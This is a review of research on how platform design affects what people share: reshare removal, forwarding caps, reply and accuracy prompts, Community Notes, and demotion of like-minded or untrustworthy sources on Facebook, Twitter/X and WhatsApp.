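Among the project's participants who saw any of the networks' posts in the 41 days before the election, those posts still made up only 0.3% of views of political content on average. Participants who saw posts from the two networks the researchers could test were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared them with similar people. Appel and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their data whether the posts affected anyone's beliefs.

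### Three months without reshares

In another of the project's experiments, reported in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to their usual feed or to one without reshared posts. The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020. The researchers expected people without reshares to see less inflammatory material and become less polarized, but also to know less about the campaign.

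People whose feeds had no reshares saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. Their news knowledge fell, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for Facebook's users in general. Polarization and other political attitudes did not detectably change.

Iyer reports that friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from Groups rose by 8 points and posts from Pages by 2. The share from politically moderate sources rose from 22.6% to 26.2%. Iyer also reports that untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%. The 6.2% figure is more than twice the untrustworthy share that the project's chronological-feed experiment found in the usual feed, so it probably measures something else.

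Guess and colleagues' results show that removing reshares is a blunt measure, because people lose the reliable news their friends pass on as well as the dubious news. A shared flood warning would disappear along with a shared rumour about ballots. The experiment made people's feeds less partisan, but it probably left some of them less informed.

Removing reshares reduced time on Facebook much less than switching to a chronological feed did. According to Iyer's summary, participants without reshares spent 64% more time on Facebook than the average American user. That is about 5% less than participants with the usual feed spent ($1.64/1.73 \approx 0.95$), while participants with the chronological feed spent 21% less. Participants without reshares also didn't move to other platforms in detectable numbers.

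The lack of change in attitudes is harder to interpret. Iyer lists several outcomes that stayed about the same, including support for political violence and how polarized people thought the country was. Perceived polarization comes close to a descriptive norm, and three months without reshares apparently didn't reduce it.

As with the chronological feed, Meta's emergency measures may have hidden an effect by making the usual feed calmer. The period of intense emergency moderation, which González-Bailón and colleagues date from 9 October to 10 December, covers about two-thirds of the experiment.

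The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so a participant who saw no reshares of a false story could still see the anger it caused in friends' original posts.

Appel and colleagues used the same experiment to study posts from the deceptive networks. Participants whose feeds had no reshares saw fewer of these posts and reacted to fewer. But these participants also used Facebook less overall, and too few people in the experiment had seen the networks' posts for the researchers to tell whether the drop was larger than for other posts.

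### Limiting how far or how widely a message travels

Platforms could also limit resharing rather than remove it. A depth cap limits how many times in succession people can pass a message on, and a breadth cap limits how many people each person can send it to. In *Learning through the grapevine*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) studied how such caps would affect the accuracy of what people hear on a platform that never checks whether a message is true.

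Their model depends on messages changing as people pass them on. They cite a meme that users reposted more than 470,000 times, changing it in about 11% of cases. They also describe a tweet that invited people to watch the filming of an advertisement, which it called a "street style shooting", in London's Oxford Circus. Within minutes, users had turned it into a warning about gunfire.

In their worked example, each person hears from three others, who each hear from three more, through four levels. Each time somebody observes or repeats the truth, there is a 15% chance that it becomes false, and false messages never become true again. After four steps, 52% of messages are still true ($0.85^4$), and after five, 44% are. Distant sources far outnumber near ones, so the listener at the end hears 58 true messages and 63 false ones.

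A depth cap that blocks the most distant level leaves the listener in the example with 22 true messages and 18 false ones. A breadth cap under which each person hears from two others on average leaves 19 true and 12 false. That result overstates the benefit of the breadth cap, because it depends on which contacts happen to remain. Averaged over every way of removing contacts, the listener gets about 16 true and 15 false messages at the same error rate. Jackson and colleagues call breadth caps the cruder tool, useful mainly when a platform can't track how far a message has travelled.

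These results assume that errors are more likely in one direction than the other, that listeners can't tell how far a message has come, and that they believe the majority of the messages they receive. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the majority of messages would stay slightly more likely to be true than false at any distance, and listeners would do better with more of them. The model also leaves out that friends tend to resemble each other. If two groups exaggerate in opposite directions, a looser cap could help people by letting them hear from both.

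Even where caps help, a platform might prefer a looser cap than is best for its users. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, users get the largest surplus of true messages over false ones when each person hears from fewer than two others, but true messages still outnumber false ones when each person hears from up to about 4.6. A company that profits from traffic could choose the looser cap and still truthfully report that most messages on its platform are accurate.

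A cap improves the mix of true and false messages, but it wouldn't improve the mix of kind and cruel ones in the same way, because an insult that people copy exactly is just as insulting after ten forwards. It would make some pile-ons smaller, but it would also reduce the reach of some fundraising appeals.

### Changing what people see or what they pass on

In the cascade formula, a 10% cut in $p$ has the same effect as a 10% cut in $k$. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) model the two separately in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. One part of their model estimates which posts each user sees, and the other estimates whether the user retweets them. They fitted it to Italians' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The model matched each month's data better than a copy of the previous month's did, except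 in March 2020, when the Covid-19 outbreak reached Italy.

They then simulated interventions that change people's behaviour, such as teaching them about manipulation in advance or reminding them to think about accuracy. These slightly reduced retweeting and slightly narrowed the range of accounts people retweeted, but did not change how far the audiences of different accounts were split into separate camps. A simulated chronological feed also reduced retweeting, but it widened the range of accounts and made the camps less separate in every month. They also found another change to the feed that improved all three outcomes, but its gains in range and separation were only about a tenth as large as the chronological feed's.

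Two measures that remove the same number of reshares could therefore affect public debate very differently. But a wider range of accounts is not necessarily a better one. Facebook's chronological feed experiment increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

Pisani and colleagues' model assumes that nobody will retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so it can't capture how people discover new accounts. On X, the ranked feed seems to have had some of its lasting effect in this way, by leading people to follow activists. The model also doesn't follow a post from one resharer to the next, so it can't simulate a cap on the length of reshare chains.

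### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has capped forwarding worldwide. Its *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test of a limit for all users, with a stricter limit of five chats at once in India. India's limit followed killings there that DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019) linked to rumours. In January 2019, WhatsApp lowered the limit for the rest of the world from 20 chats to five. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time.

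WhatsApp can't read messages because they are end-to-end encrypted, but it can still slow those that have been forwarded many times. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message carries a hidden counter that rises with each forward and doesn't record who sent it. The one-chat rule therefore combines the two caps in Jackson and colleagues' model, because it tightens the breadth limit once a message reaches a certain depth. The rule is much looser than the model's caps, though, because it limits only how many chats a person can choose at once. That person can still forward the same message again to another chat, so in practice the limit works as friction.

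WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwards by 25% worldwide. About two weeks after the one-chat rule began, the company said the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70% (quoted in TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

The 25% drop in forwards is a poor measure of how much any one person changed, because the more readily messages spread, the smaller the individual change needed to produce it. If each copy of a message led on average to 0.8 further copies, people would have needed to forward only 6% less to cut all forwards by a quarter. If each copy led to only 0.2 further copies, they would have needed to forward 21% less.

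It's also hard to tell how much of either fall WhatsApp's limits caused, because the company compared forwarding before and after each change, without a group of users who kept the old rules. In April 2020, forwarding had just increased significantly as the pandemic spread, and part of that increase might have faded anyway. Still, a 70% fall in two weeks is large enough that the one-chat rule probably caused much of it.

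An outside simulation gives a less optimistic view of the five-chat limit. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around each country's elections and recorded the images people posted. They built a network linking groups that shared members, then simulated a false message spreading through it with forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups per person.

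Lower limits slowed the message roughly tenfold, though the researchers' conclusion gives delays of up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256. No limit stopped the message, and even with a limit of five groups, a highly contagious one eventually reached everyone because so many of the groups shared members.

In most of these simulations, however, people stayed willing to forward a message indefinitely. In reality, interest fades, and 80% of the images that Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared from the groups within two days. If a rumour takes ten days to reach a group, people there may no longer care about it, so a delay can reduce its total audience. When simulated messages had a limited life, the short-lived ones reached fewer people. But with the real gaps between posts from India, a message still reached 60% of users in about 200 minutes.

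People can also get around the counter. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil. Among duplicates of images and other media that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, 59% did not carry the mark. Saving a picture and sending it as a new message presumably resets the counter. Someone who wants to spread a false claim has more reason to do this than someone passing on a joke, so the limit may most restrict the casual forwards that do least harm.

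WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* describes a further limit, added since 2020, that lets people send an already forwarded message to only one group chat at a time. This should matter more than a limit on private chats, because a message to a group can reach hundreds of people.

Nobody knows how much any of these limits reduces the false content people see. WhatsApp can count forwards worldwide, but encryption prevents it from seeing which ones contain rumours. Researchers can read messages only in public groups, whose members are often strangers who joined to talk politics. WhatsApp pointed out in 2020 that people also forward useful information and prayers, and had used the service to organize public support for health workers. A drop in such messages may account for much of the 70% fall. If people kept forwarding rumours they found urgent but stopped forwarding prayers,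 false content would make up a larger share of forwarded messages.

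## Do prompts and extra steps change what people share and post?

WhatsApp's forwarding limits make messages more tiresome to pass on, but they don't ask people to think about them. Other platforms have tried showing a question when someone presses "Reply" or "Retweet". The person can dismiss it and carry on. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* for more designs that slow people down, because platforms built for speed often sacrifice deliberation and trust to engagement and advertising. But slowing people down could improve what they post or only reduce how much they post, depending on why they stop.

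### Why an extra step might work

One reason is the extra effort. Someone who half-wants to share a joke may not press a second button. Effort should reduce all sharing, especially of the things people care least about sharing, which aren't necessarily the false or cruel ones.

A prompt may also make people think. Someone about to share a headline because it is shocking may notice, when asked, that it looks dubious. Thinking should stop people from sharing only what they would reject on reflection, so it won't stop them from sharing false claims they sincerely believe.

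A prompt may instead remind people that others will judge them. "Do you want to review this before posting?" implies that somebody might disapprove, so the prompt conveys a mild injunctive norm. This effect should be strongest for people who care what their audience thinks.

The reason a prompt or extra step works matters for norms, because one that only adds effort stops working when the platform removes it. People who have reconsidered, or who have learned that others disapprove, might keep behaving differently.

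### Asking people to review an angry reply

The largest published trial of a prompt asking people to review a potentially harmful reply before posting it ran on Twitter for six weeks from late February 2021. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) used software to look for English-language replies likely to contain threats, harassment or personal attacks. The trial enrolled 219,052 people, each when they first tried to send such a reply, and randomly assigned half of them to see a box. The box showed their reply and asked whether they wanted to review it, with buttons to post, edit or delete. The other half posted without interruption.

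People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and judged 37 to be less offensive, 60 just as offensive and 3 worse. In 23 cases the writer had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 had disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Outside readers, who saw only the final versions of 1,113 revised replies, found about a third of them inoffensive. So the prompt stopped or cleaned up roughly 16% of the replies it interrupted. Twitter announced that Americans changed or deleted their replies over 30% of the time, and Brazilians about 47%, but such figures include edits that left the insult in place.

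Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. About three-quarters of that drop happened when the prompt appeared. The average person in the group saw it about 1.9 times, and 16% of 1.9 is 0.3 replies. The overall effect was small partly because the prompt interrupted only about a third of the offensive replies people wrote. Twitter showed it to each person at most twice a day, and the heaviest offenders presumably wrote many more offensive replies than that.

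The rest of the drop came from people writing fewer offensive replies. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second reply that would trigger the box, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Effort alone wouldn't explain this, unless people were avoiding the nuisance of the box. But the software that triggered the box also measured the later replies, so someone who had learned to put asterisks in their insults might have avoided detection without becoming more polite.

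The box also became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after that. Frequent offenders cancelled and revised their first prompted reply about as often as occasional ones, so their habits don't seem to have made them less responsive, at least while the box was new.

Katsaros and colleagues looked at how people outside the experiment answered these replies. About 2.9% of the answers to the prompted group were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the other group, a difference of about one answer in 500. We would expect this if milder replies provoke fewer insults, but the comparison isn't fully random, because the prompt had removed some of the replies that people might have answered.

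The prompted group didn't write fewer replies overall, and a fall of more than about 1% is unlikely. This is some evidence that such prompts don't silence people, though offensive replies were only about 3% of the total. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. They tested one message against no message, so they couldn't tell whether people changed their minds because of the delay, the chance to reread, or the hint of disapproval.

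Experiments on Nextdoor offer a clue. When the network quietly hid offensive posts, users wrote as many of them as before. Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with an earlier Nextdoor study by Kim and colleagues, in which showing people a single screen of guidelines as they joined a community reduced the number of comments that others reported. The guidelines and Twitter's box both give writers some idea of how others will receive their words, while silent hiding does not. But these experiments differ in many other ways, including how rude people were to begin with.

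### When the prompt appears on everything

Twitter had tried a much less selective change on 20 October 2020, two weeks before the presidential election. For all users, pressing the retweet button now opened a window that invited them to add a comment. The company hoped that people would think about what they were sharing and spread less misinformation.

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets that American news outlets posted around that date. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, and visits to the outlets' websites fell as well. As with WhatsApp's forwards, individual users may have changed their habits by less than the drop in retweets suggests.

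The change didn't improve the mix of news. In a column about the paper, Ershov and Morales report that outlets with a poor record for accuracy lost no more retweets than more accurate ones, and perhaps fewer. Twitter applied the same rule to everyone, but it still changed whose news people saw, because liberal outlets lost about 20% of their retweets and conservative outlets about 5%. If a liberal and a conservative outlet had each been getting 1,000 retweets, they would now get 800 and 950, and the conservative outlet's share would rise from 50% to 54%.

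Twitter changed the button for all users at once, so there was no comparison group, and the news at the time may account for some of the overall fall. The gap between liberal and conservative outlets is harder to explain by the news. Ershov and Morales also looked at individual users who shared news, and found that conservatives changed their behaviour much less. They found the same pattern for college football teams, whose tweets lost fewer retweets if the college was in a mostly Republican county. They conclude that conservative users were more inclined to ignore the prompt, but the data don't show why. Possible reasons include distrust of Twitter and stronger motivation to share in the weeks before the election, though the latter would hardly apply to football.

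If the window had made people consider accuracy, unreliable outlets should have lost the most shares. The result looks more like an effect of the extra step itself, which discourages the people who mind it most. Twitter withdrew the change that December.

### Four measures in one experiment

Experiments on prompts meant to reduce the sharing of false news usually test one kind at a time. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds during the 2022 midterm campaign. They showed 3,501 American Twitter users the same four political tweets. Two were true, including one about applications for student debt relief, and two were false, including one claiming that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. Participants could then share one of the tweets on their own account, or none.

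Before choosing, one group got no intervention. Another had to confirm with an extra click, a third read a warning that a lot of false news circulates and that they should think carefully, a fourth was offered fact-checks of the two false tweets, and a fifth had to rate all four tweets for accuracy and partisanship.

Without any measure, 28.0% of people chose a false tweet and 29.7% chose a true one. The table shows how each measure changed these figures, in percentage points, and how the researchers' model divides each change among three causes.

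| Measure | Tweets | Total change | Changed beliefs | Reputation | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra click | False | −3.8 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Extra click | True | −0.1 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −3.7 |
| Warning | False | −11.5 | −1.2 | −7.6 | −2.7 |
| Warning | True | +7.6 | +0.7 | +11.3 | −4.4 |
| Offer of fact-checks | False | −13.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −10.5 |
| Offer of fact-checks | True | −8.1 | +0.6 | +6.0 | −14.6 |
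| Rating the tweets | False | −13.8 | −0.7 | −5.6 | −7.5 |
| Rating the tweets | True | −2.5 | +0.1 | +7.9 | −10.6 |

The warning was the only measure that both reduced false sharing and increased true sharing. Offering fact-checks reduced sharing of both kinds. Rating the tweets cut false sharing by about half and had little effect on true sharing. The effect of the extra click was barely distinguishable from chance.

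The rise in true sharing could be partly due to the experiment's design. Participants could pick only one tweet, so someone the warning discouraged from sharing a false tweet might have picked a true one instead. On a real feed, people can share both or neither. The figures also count a first click as a share. In the group with no intervention, 57.7% said they would share a tweet, but only 11.3% completed every step needed to post it.

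To divide up the effects, the researchers first asked everyone how likely each tweet was to be true and which party it favoured, with a cash reward for accuracy. This showed how far each measure had changed people's beliefs. Then they looked only at people who had shared something, and estimated what made a person choose one tweet over another. In their model, the appeal of tweet $j$ to person $i$ is

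$$V_{ij} = \alpha_j + \alpha_1 \nu_{ij} + \alpha_2 \pi_{ij} + \alpha_3 \nu_{ij}\pi_{ij}$$

where $\nu$ is how likely the person thinks the tweet is to be true, from 0 to 1, $\pi$ is how well it fits their politics, and $\alpha_j$ covers whatever else makes the tweet attractive. Suppose two tweets are equally attractive and politically neutral, and somebody thinks one has an 80% chance of being true and the other 20%. With no measure, $\alpha_1$ was 1.04, which makes that person about 1.9 times as likely to share the more believable tweet ($e^{1.04 \times 0.6}$). After the warning, $\alpha_1$ was 2.14, and the ratio becomes 3.6. People's beliefs had hardly changed, but they paid more attention to them.

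Finally, the researchers attributed the remaining drop in sharing to effort. The effort added by the warning reduced sharing about as much as one extra click, while the effort added by the offer of fact-checks made people about 20 percentage points less likely to share anything. The fact-check effect would probably be smaller in practice, since the experiment offered fact-checks even to people who only wanted to share something true.

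Guriev and colleagues argue that the measures lead people to give truth more weight by reminding them that sharing false news could make them look ignorant to well-informed followers. This concern for reputation is the biggest cause of the warning's effect on false tweets, but effort accounts for more of the effect of the other three measures. Reputation still explains why true and false tweets fared differently, because effort reduces sharing of both.

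But reputation is an assumption of the model. Nobody asked participants what they thought their followers would think. People who dislike passing on falsehoods, even when no one would find out, would produce the same results. The experiment is good evidence that a short warning can make people act on what they already believe, but it doesn't show whether they do so because they are thinking harder or because they fear being judged.

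The researchers also used the model to simulate teaching people to spot false news. If the proportion of users who could tell true from false with certainty rose from 4% to 6%, the model predicts that false sharing would fall by 6.6 points and true sharing would rise by 13.1, almost entirely because people would expect their followers to be better at spotting false news. This is a very large effect for such a small change, and it depends on users accurately judging how well informed their followers are. Real people seldom can, judging by how badly they estimate their followers' anger.

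### Reminders to think about accuracy

The warning in that experiment is a type of accuracy prompt, which the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleague David Rand have studied since 2017. The idea came from a gap between what people believe and what they share. Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) found that people could tell true headlines about Covid-19 from false ones fairly well when asked to, but the truth of a headline had little effect on whether they said they would share it. If people share false headlines because they aren't thinking about accuracy, a reminder should help.

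In an early test, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), 856 people decided which headlines about the virus they would share. Half of them first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, supposedly to help the researchers with another study. This group was better than the other half at choosing true headlines over false ones.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 people. The prompts cut people's intentions to share false headlines by 10%. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, which reviews the same work, gives the overall effect as a 72% increase in "sharing discernment". The two figures are compatible because discernment is the gap between how often people share true and false headlines, and that gap is usually small. For example, if people would share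 40% of true headlines and 35% of false ones, the gap is 5 points. Cutting the sharing of false headlines by a tenth lowers it to 31.5% and widens the gap to 8.5 points, a 70% increase.

Other researchers have questioned how strong the effect is. When Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the Covid-19 experiment in 2021, they found no effect among their first 701 participants and a small one after enlarging the sample to 1,583. Some researchers also thought that the prompts didn't work on Republicans. The two sides of that dispute jointly analysed 21 studies with 27,828 people and published *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024). In all 70 versions of their analysis, the prompts improved the choices of Republicans and conservatives. When the prompt asked people to rate one headline, the improvement differed significantly between the two parties. The researchers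 still disagree about whether prompts in general work less well on Republicans.

Participants in all these experiments said what they would share, and they knew they were answering a survey. In the first field test, published in *Nature* in 2021, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to about 5,400 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable sites, asking them to rate one headline. Afterwards, these users linked to somewhat more reliable sites.

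*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes two much larger tests, one run by a team at Meta and the other by academics. In an experiment with 33 million Facebook users, Meta's researchers replaced about three of the ads that some users saw over three weeks with reminders about accuracy, while others saw only ordinary ads. Users might see a reminder such as a picture with tips for thinking critically or a nine-second video about emotional language.

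In the hour after the first reminder, people who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to do so again, a fall from roughly 220 people in every 10,000 to 214. The reminders had no detectable effect on the 93.5% of users who had shared none that week, and they didn't significantly reduce the sharing of other posts. Because the reminders were advertisements, which don't make sharing harder, added effort can't explain this result. It is the best evidence that a reminder alone can make people more careful.

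The researchers detected no difference over the full three weeks. In the pooled survey experiments, the effect didn't fade significantly from one headline to the next, but participants saw those headlines within minutes of each other, while people on Facebook had hours or days to forget.

The academic team therefore repeated the reminder much more often, showing Twitter users about three accuracy advertisements a day for more than a week. They rotated 50 videos to keep people from ignoring them. Active users who had recently shared low-quality content became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share links to unreliable sites. Lin and Pennycook conclude that attention drifts and a platform would have to keep redirecting it to accuracy. The trial was too short to show whether people would learn to ignore varied reminders too, as they did with Twitter's box.

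Accuracy prompts are also limited because they reduce sharing only of claims that people already suspect are false. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* acknowledges that its surveys may not have included the "super-spreaders" who share huge amounts of misinformation. The Twitter advertisements did reach highly active users with a history of sharing poor sources, so their modest effect is more encouraging than the larger effect in surveys.

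Accuracy reminders seem to change what people share more than what they trust. In *Trust issues*, a study of teenagers, older participants who got a reminder shared fewer inaccurate websites and more accurate ones, but the reminder had no effect on which sources they trusted.

### How much friction is enough?

If prompts work partly by teaching people, a platform might need only a few of them. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) explored this with a simulated network. At each step, some simulated users either write a new post or reshare one from their feed, with equal probability. They normally reshare the most engaging posts, but with probability $f$, a prompt stops them from resharing. Users may also learn from a prompt, and will then sometimes choose posts by quality.

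When users learned nothing, prompts reduced the number of reshares but did not change the average quality of posts. When users always learned, prompts that stopped one reshare in ten raised average quality by more than a third. Stopping more than one in ten did not raise quality further.

One prompt is enough to teach a simulated user, so even infrequent prompts can teach most users. If prompts stop one reshare in ten, about 65% of users will have seen one after ten reshare attempts ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), and 88% after twenty. If prompts stop half of all reshares, nearly all users will have seen one after ten attempts, but the platform keeps blocking half the reshares of users who have already learned to choose well.

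The finding that friction alone doesn't improve quality follows almost directly from the model's design, in which prompts appear equally often on good and bad posts. It applies to prompts like Twitter's retweet window, but we can't infer much from it about prompts that appear only on abusive replies. The finding about learning is less certain because simulated users never forget what a prompt taught them, whereas the Facebook reminders had no detectable effect beyond the first hour. The researchers only proposed a field experiment in which people would answer a quiz question about the platform's rules before sharing.

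### Letting people see what other readers think

A platform can make the fear of being judged more concrete by showing people that others have already judged a post. *The Misleading count* reports experiments in the United States and Britain that showed on each post how many people had marked it as misleading. The count reduced people's stated likelihood of sharing by 0.23 SD among Democrats and 0.17 SD among Republicans in the first experiment. In the second, a high count reduced it by 0.29 SD among Labour voters and 0.11 SD among Conservatives. But Republicans and Conservatives were less likely to share these posts even without the count, so it had less sharing to prevent. The same could be true of other experiments in which conservatives seem to respond less.

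Messages from well-known people may also reduce harmful sharing. Hause Lin, who led the study of accuracy advertisements, has since worked on a test in Nigeria of videos in which celebrities spoke out against ethnic hatred. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that people who saw the videos were less likely to share hateful posts but also tended to spend less time on Twitter. That drop gives a company that earns money from users' time a reason not to repeat the experiment.

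Asking people to check a post can also backfire if the platform's ranking rewards any kind of attention. J. Nathan Matias, who ran the r/science experiment with posted rules, tested this on r/worldnews, another large Reddit community, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2023. He randomly assigned 1,104 discussions of articles from unreliable sources to three groups. One group had a message at the top asking readers to look for evidence for or against the article, another had a message that also asked them to vote on the article, and the third had no message.

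Readers did more fact-checking in the discussions with a message, and the articles there got lower vote scores on average. Where the message asked only for fact-checking, Reddit's algorithm, which no one had changed, moved the articles down by as much as 25 places on average, enough to take one off the front page. The extra comments could have raised the articles' ranking instead, and they might do so on a platform that weights replies as heavily as X does. A prompt that works by starting an argument therefore needs testing on each platform where it will be used.

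X has made fact-checking by readers a permanent feature through Community Notes, which appear only after people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note, and compared those that got one with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting had happened before the note arrived. Slow reports from users caused the same problem in the first Nextdoor trial. The study wasn't randomized, so posts that got notes may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

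It is also hard to say which of the three explanations applies to notes, because a note gives readers new information and also shows anyone about to repost that their followers will see the correction.

Labels from professional fact-checkers also work, at least in surveys. Glauser describes a study by Cameron Martel in which labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25% among more than 14,000 Americans. The labels cut sharing by over 16% even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. They changed beliefs more than the fact-checks in Guriev and colleagues' experiment did, probably because people in that experiment had to choose to read the fact-checks.

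In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers and rely on notes like X's. Martel told Glauser that people are likely to trust such notes if the process behind them is transparent and reasonable. The supply of notes may be a bigger problem, since volunteers have to write them. Submissions on X dropped substantially around March 2025, when the company launched a version of its chatbot, Grok, that users could ask to check a post. Users may have found it easier to ask a chatbot than to write a note, although the timing alone doesn't prove this. In the same research, ratings by Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, mostly matched the notes, but the chatbots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts marked misleading in the notes.

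## What happens when particular accounts or sources are given more or less reach?

A few accounts often supply most of the material a platform wants less of. In 2020, for example, about 1% of Facebook users did most of the resharing of false posts. A platform can reduce the reach of those accounts and leave everyone else alone, whereas a prompt interrupts everyone who tries to share something.

A platform can reduce an account's reach by demoting its posts, no longer recommending them to people who don't follow the account, or banning the account. Users also change an account's reach when they follow or unfollow it.

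How much an account loses when its reach is reduced depends on where its views come from. An account that gets 8,000 of its 20,000 daily views from followers and the rest from recommendations loses 60% of its views if it is no longer recommended. A celebrity who gets 19,000 of 20,000 views from followers loses 5%. Demotion also reduces an account's views from followers, but only from those with a ranked feed.

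### Showing people less from their own side

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a strong demotion of content from like-minded sources on 23,377 Facebook users for three months, as part of Meta's 2020 election project. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and gave each Page or group the average score of its audience. For a conservative participant, Meta demoted everything from friends, Pages and groups that scored 0.6 or more, including nonpolitical posts such as recipes and baby photos. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with nearly empty feeds.

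| Share of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Own side demoted |
|---|---|---|
| From sources on the person's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

More of the freed space went to politically neutral sources than to sources with opposing views, because Facebook fills most of a feed from accounts the user already follows, and few of those have opposing views.

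The demotion had no measurable effect on eight main measures of attitude, including affective polarization, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. For affective polarization, the experiment could detect a change as small as 0.019 SD among the participants, although weighting them to resemble Facebook's users makes the estimate less precise. It would therefore have had a good chance of detecting an effect like the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found with their five rankers.

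However, the demotion changed whose posts people saw much more than how hostile the posts were. It removed just over one uncivil post from the roughly 260 posts the average participant saw each day. This was a far smaller cut in hostility than the one that warmed people's feelings on X. Nyhan and colleagues' result is good evidence that breaking up echo chambers does little by itself, at least over three months. The researchers chose to reduce like-minded posts for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing such posts might raise polarization by more than reducing them would lower it.

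Participants were also more likely to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek out agreeable material regardless of the algorithm. But the demotion could also produce this pattern, because a post with a lowered score appears only if Facebook predicts an unusually strong reaction to it. The remaining posts were therefore probably the most provocative or endearing ones.

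### Removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods

A second experiment from the project chose sources by their record for accuracy. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, first measured how much all active American adults on the two platforms saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to a commentary on the University of Technology Sydney website by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher there.

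Exposure was very uneven. About 53 million Facebook accounts, 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of the material, about 13 times as much per account as the other 77%. For the most exposed 2.5%, or nearly 6 million accounts, roughly 60% of the political and social posts they saw from Pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources. People in that group could easily conclude that most political talk looks like this, while a typical user would hardly be aware of it.

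For three months around the election, the researchers removed these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, which reduced that half's exposure to them by about 70%. They measured ten outcomes for Facebook and ten for Instagram, such as polarization, trust in the media, whether people believed false claims and how well they could distinguish them from true ones, and none changed measurably. The same was true of people who had seen a lot of such material beforehand.

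The result for heavy consumers is the weakest because there were fewer of them. If the most exposed 2.5% also made up 2.5% of the volunteers, there would be about 400 of them, or 200 in each half of the experiment. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 SD or more, ten times the size of those Stray and colleagues found.

Rizoiu calls the study good science but objects to what technology companies may claim based on it. The study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice. Those partners published about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, though software then matched their verdicts to far more posts. Sources they missed counted as trustworthy. On one subject, Covid-19 vaccines, researchers have estimated that unflagged misleading posts had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. *Misleading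 COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports the same team's exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine if Facebook users had not seen vaccine-sceptical posts.

This objection weakens the claim that exposure to falsehood was rare more than it weakens the experiment. The experiment still shows what happens when a platform removes the sources it has already identified. Its null result is harder to apply to falsehood in general, because participants kept seeing whatever the fact-checkers had missed.

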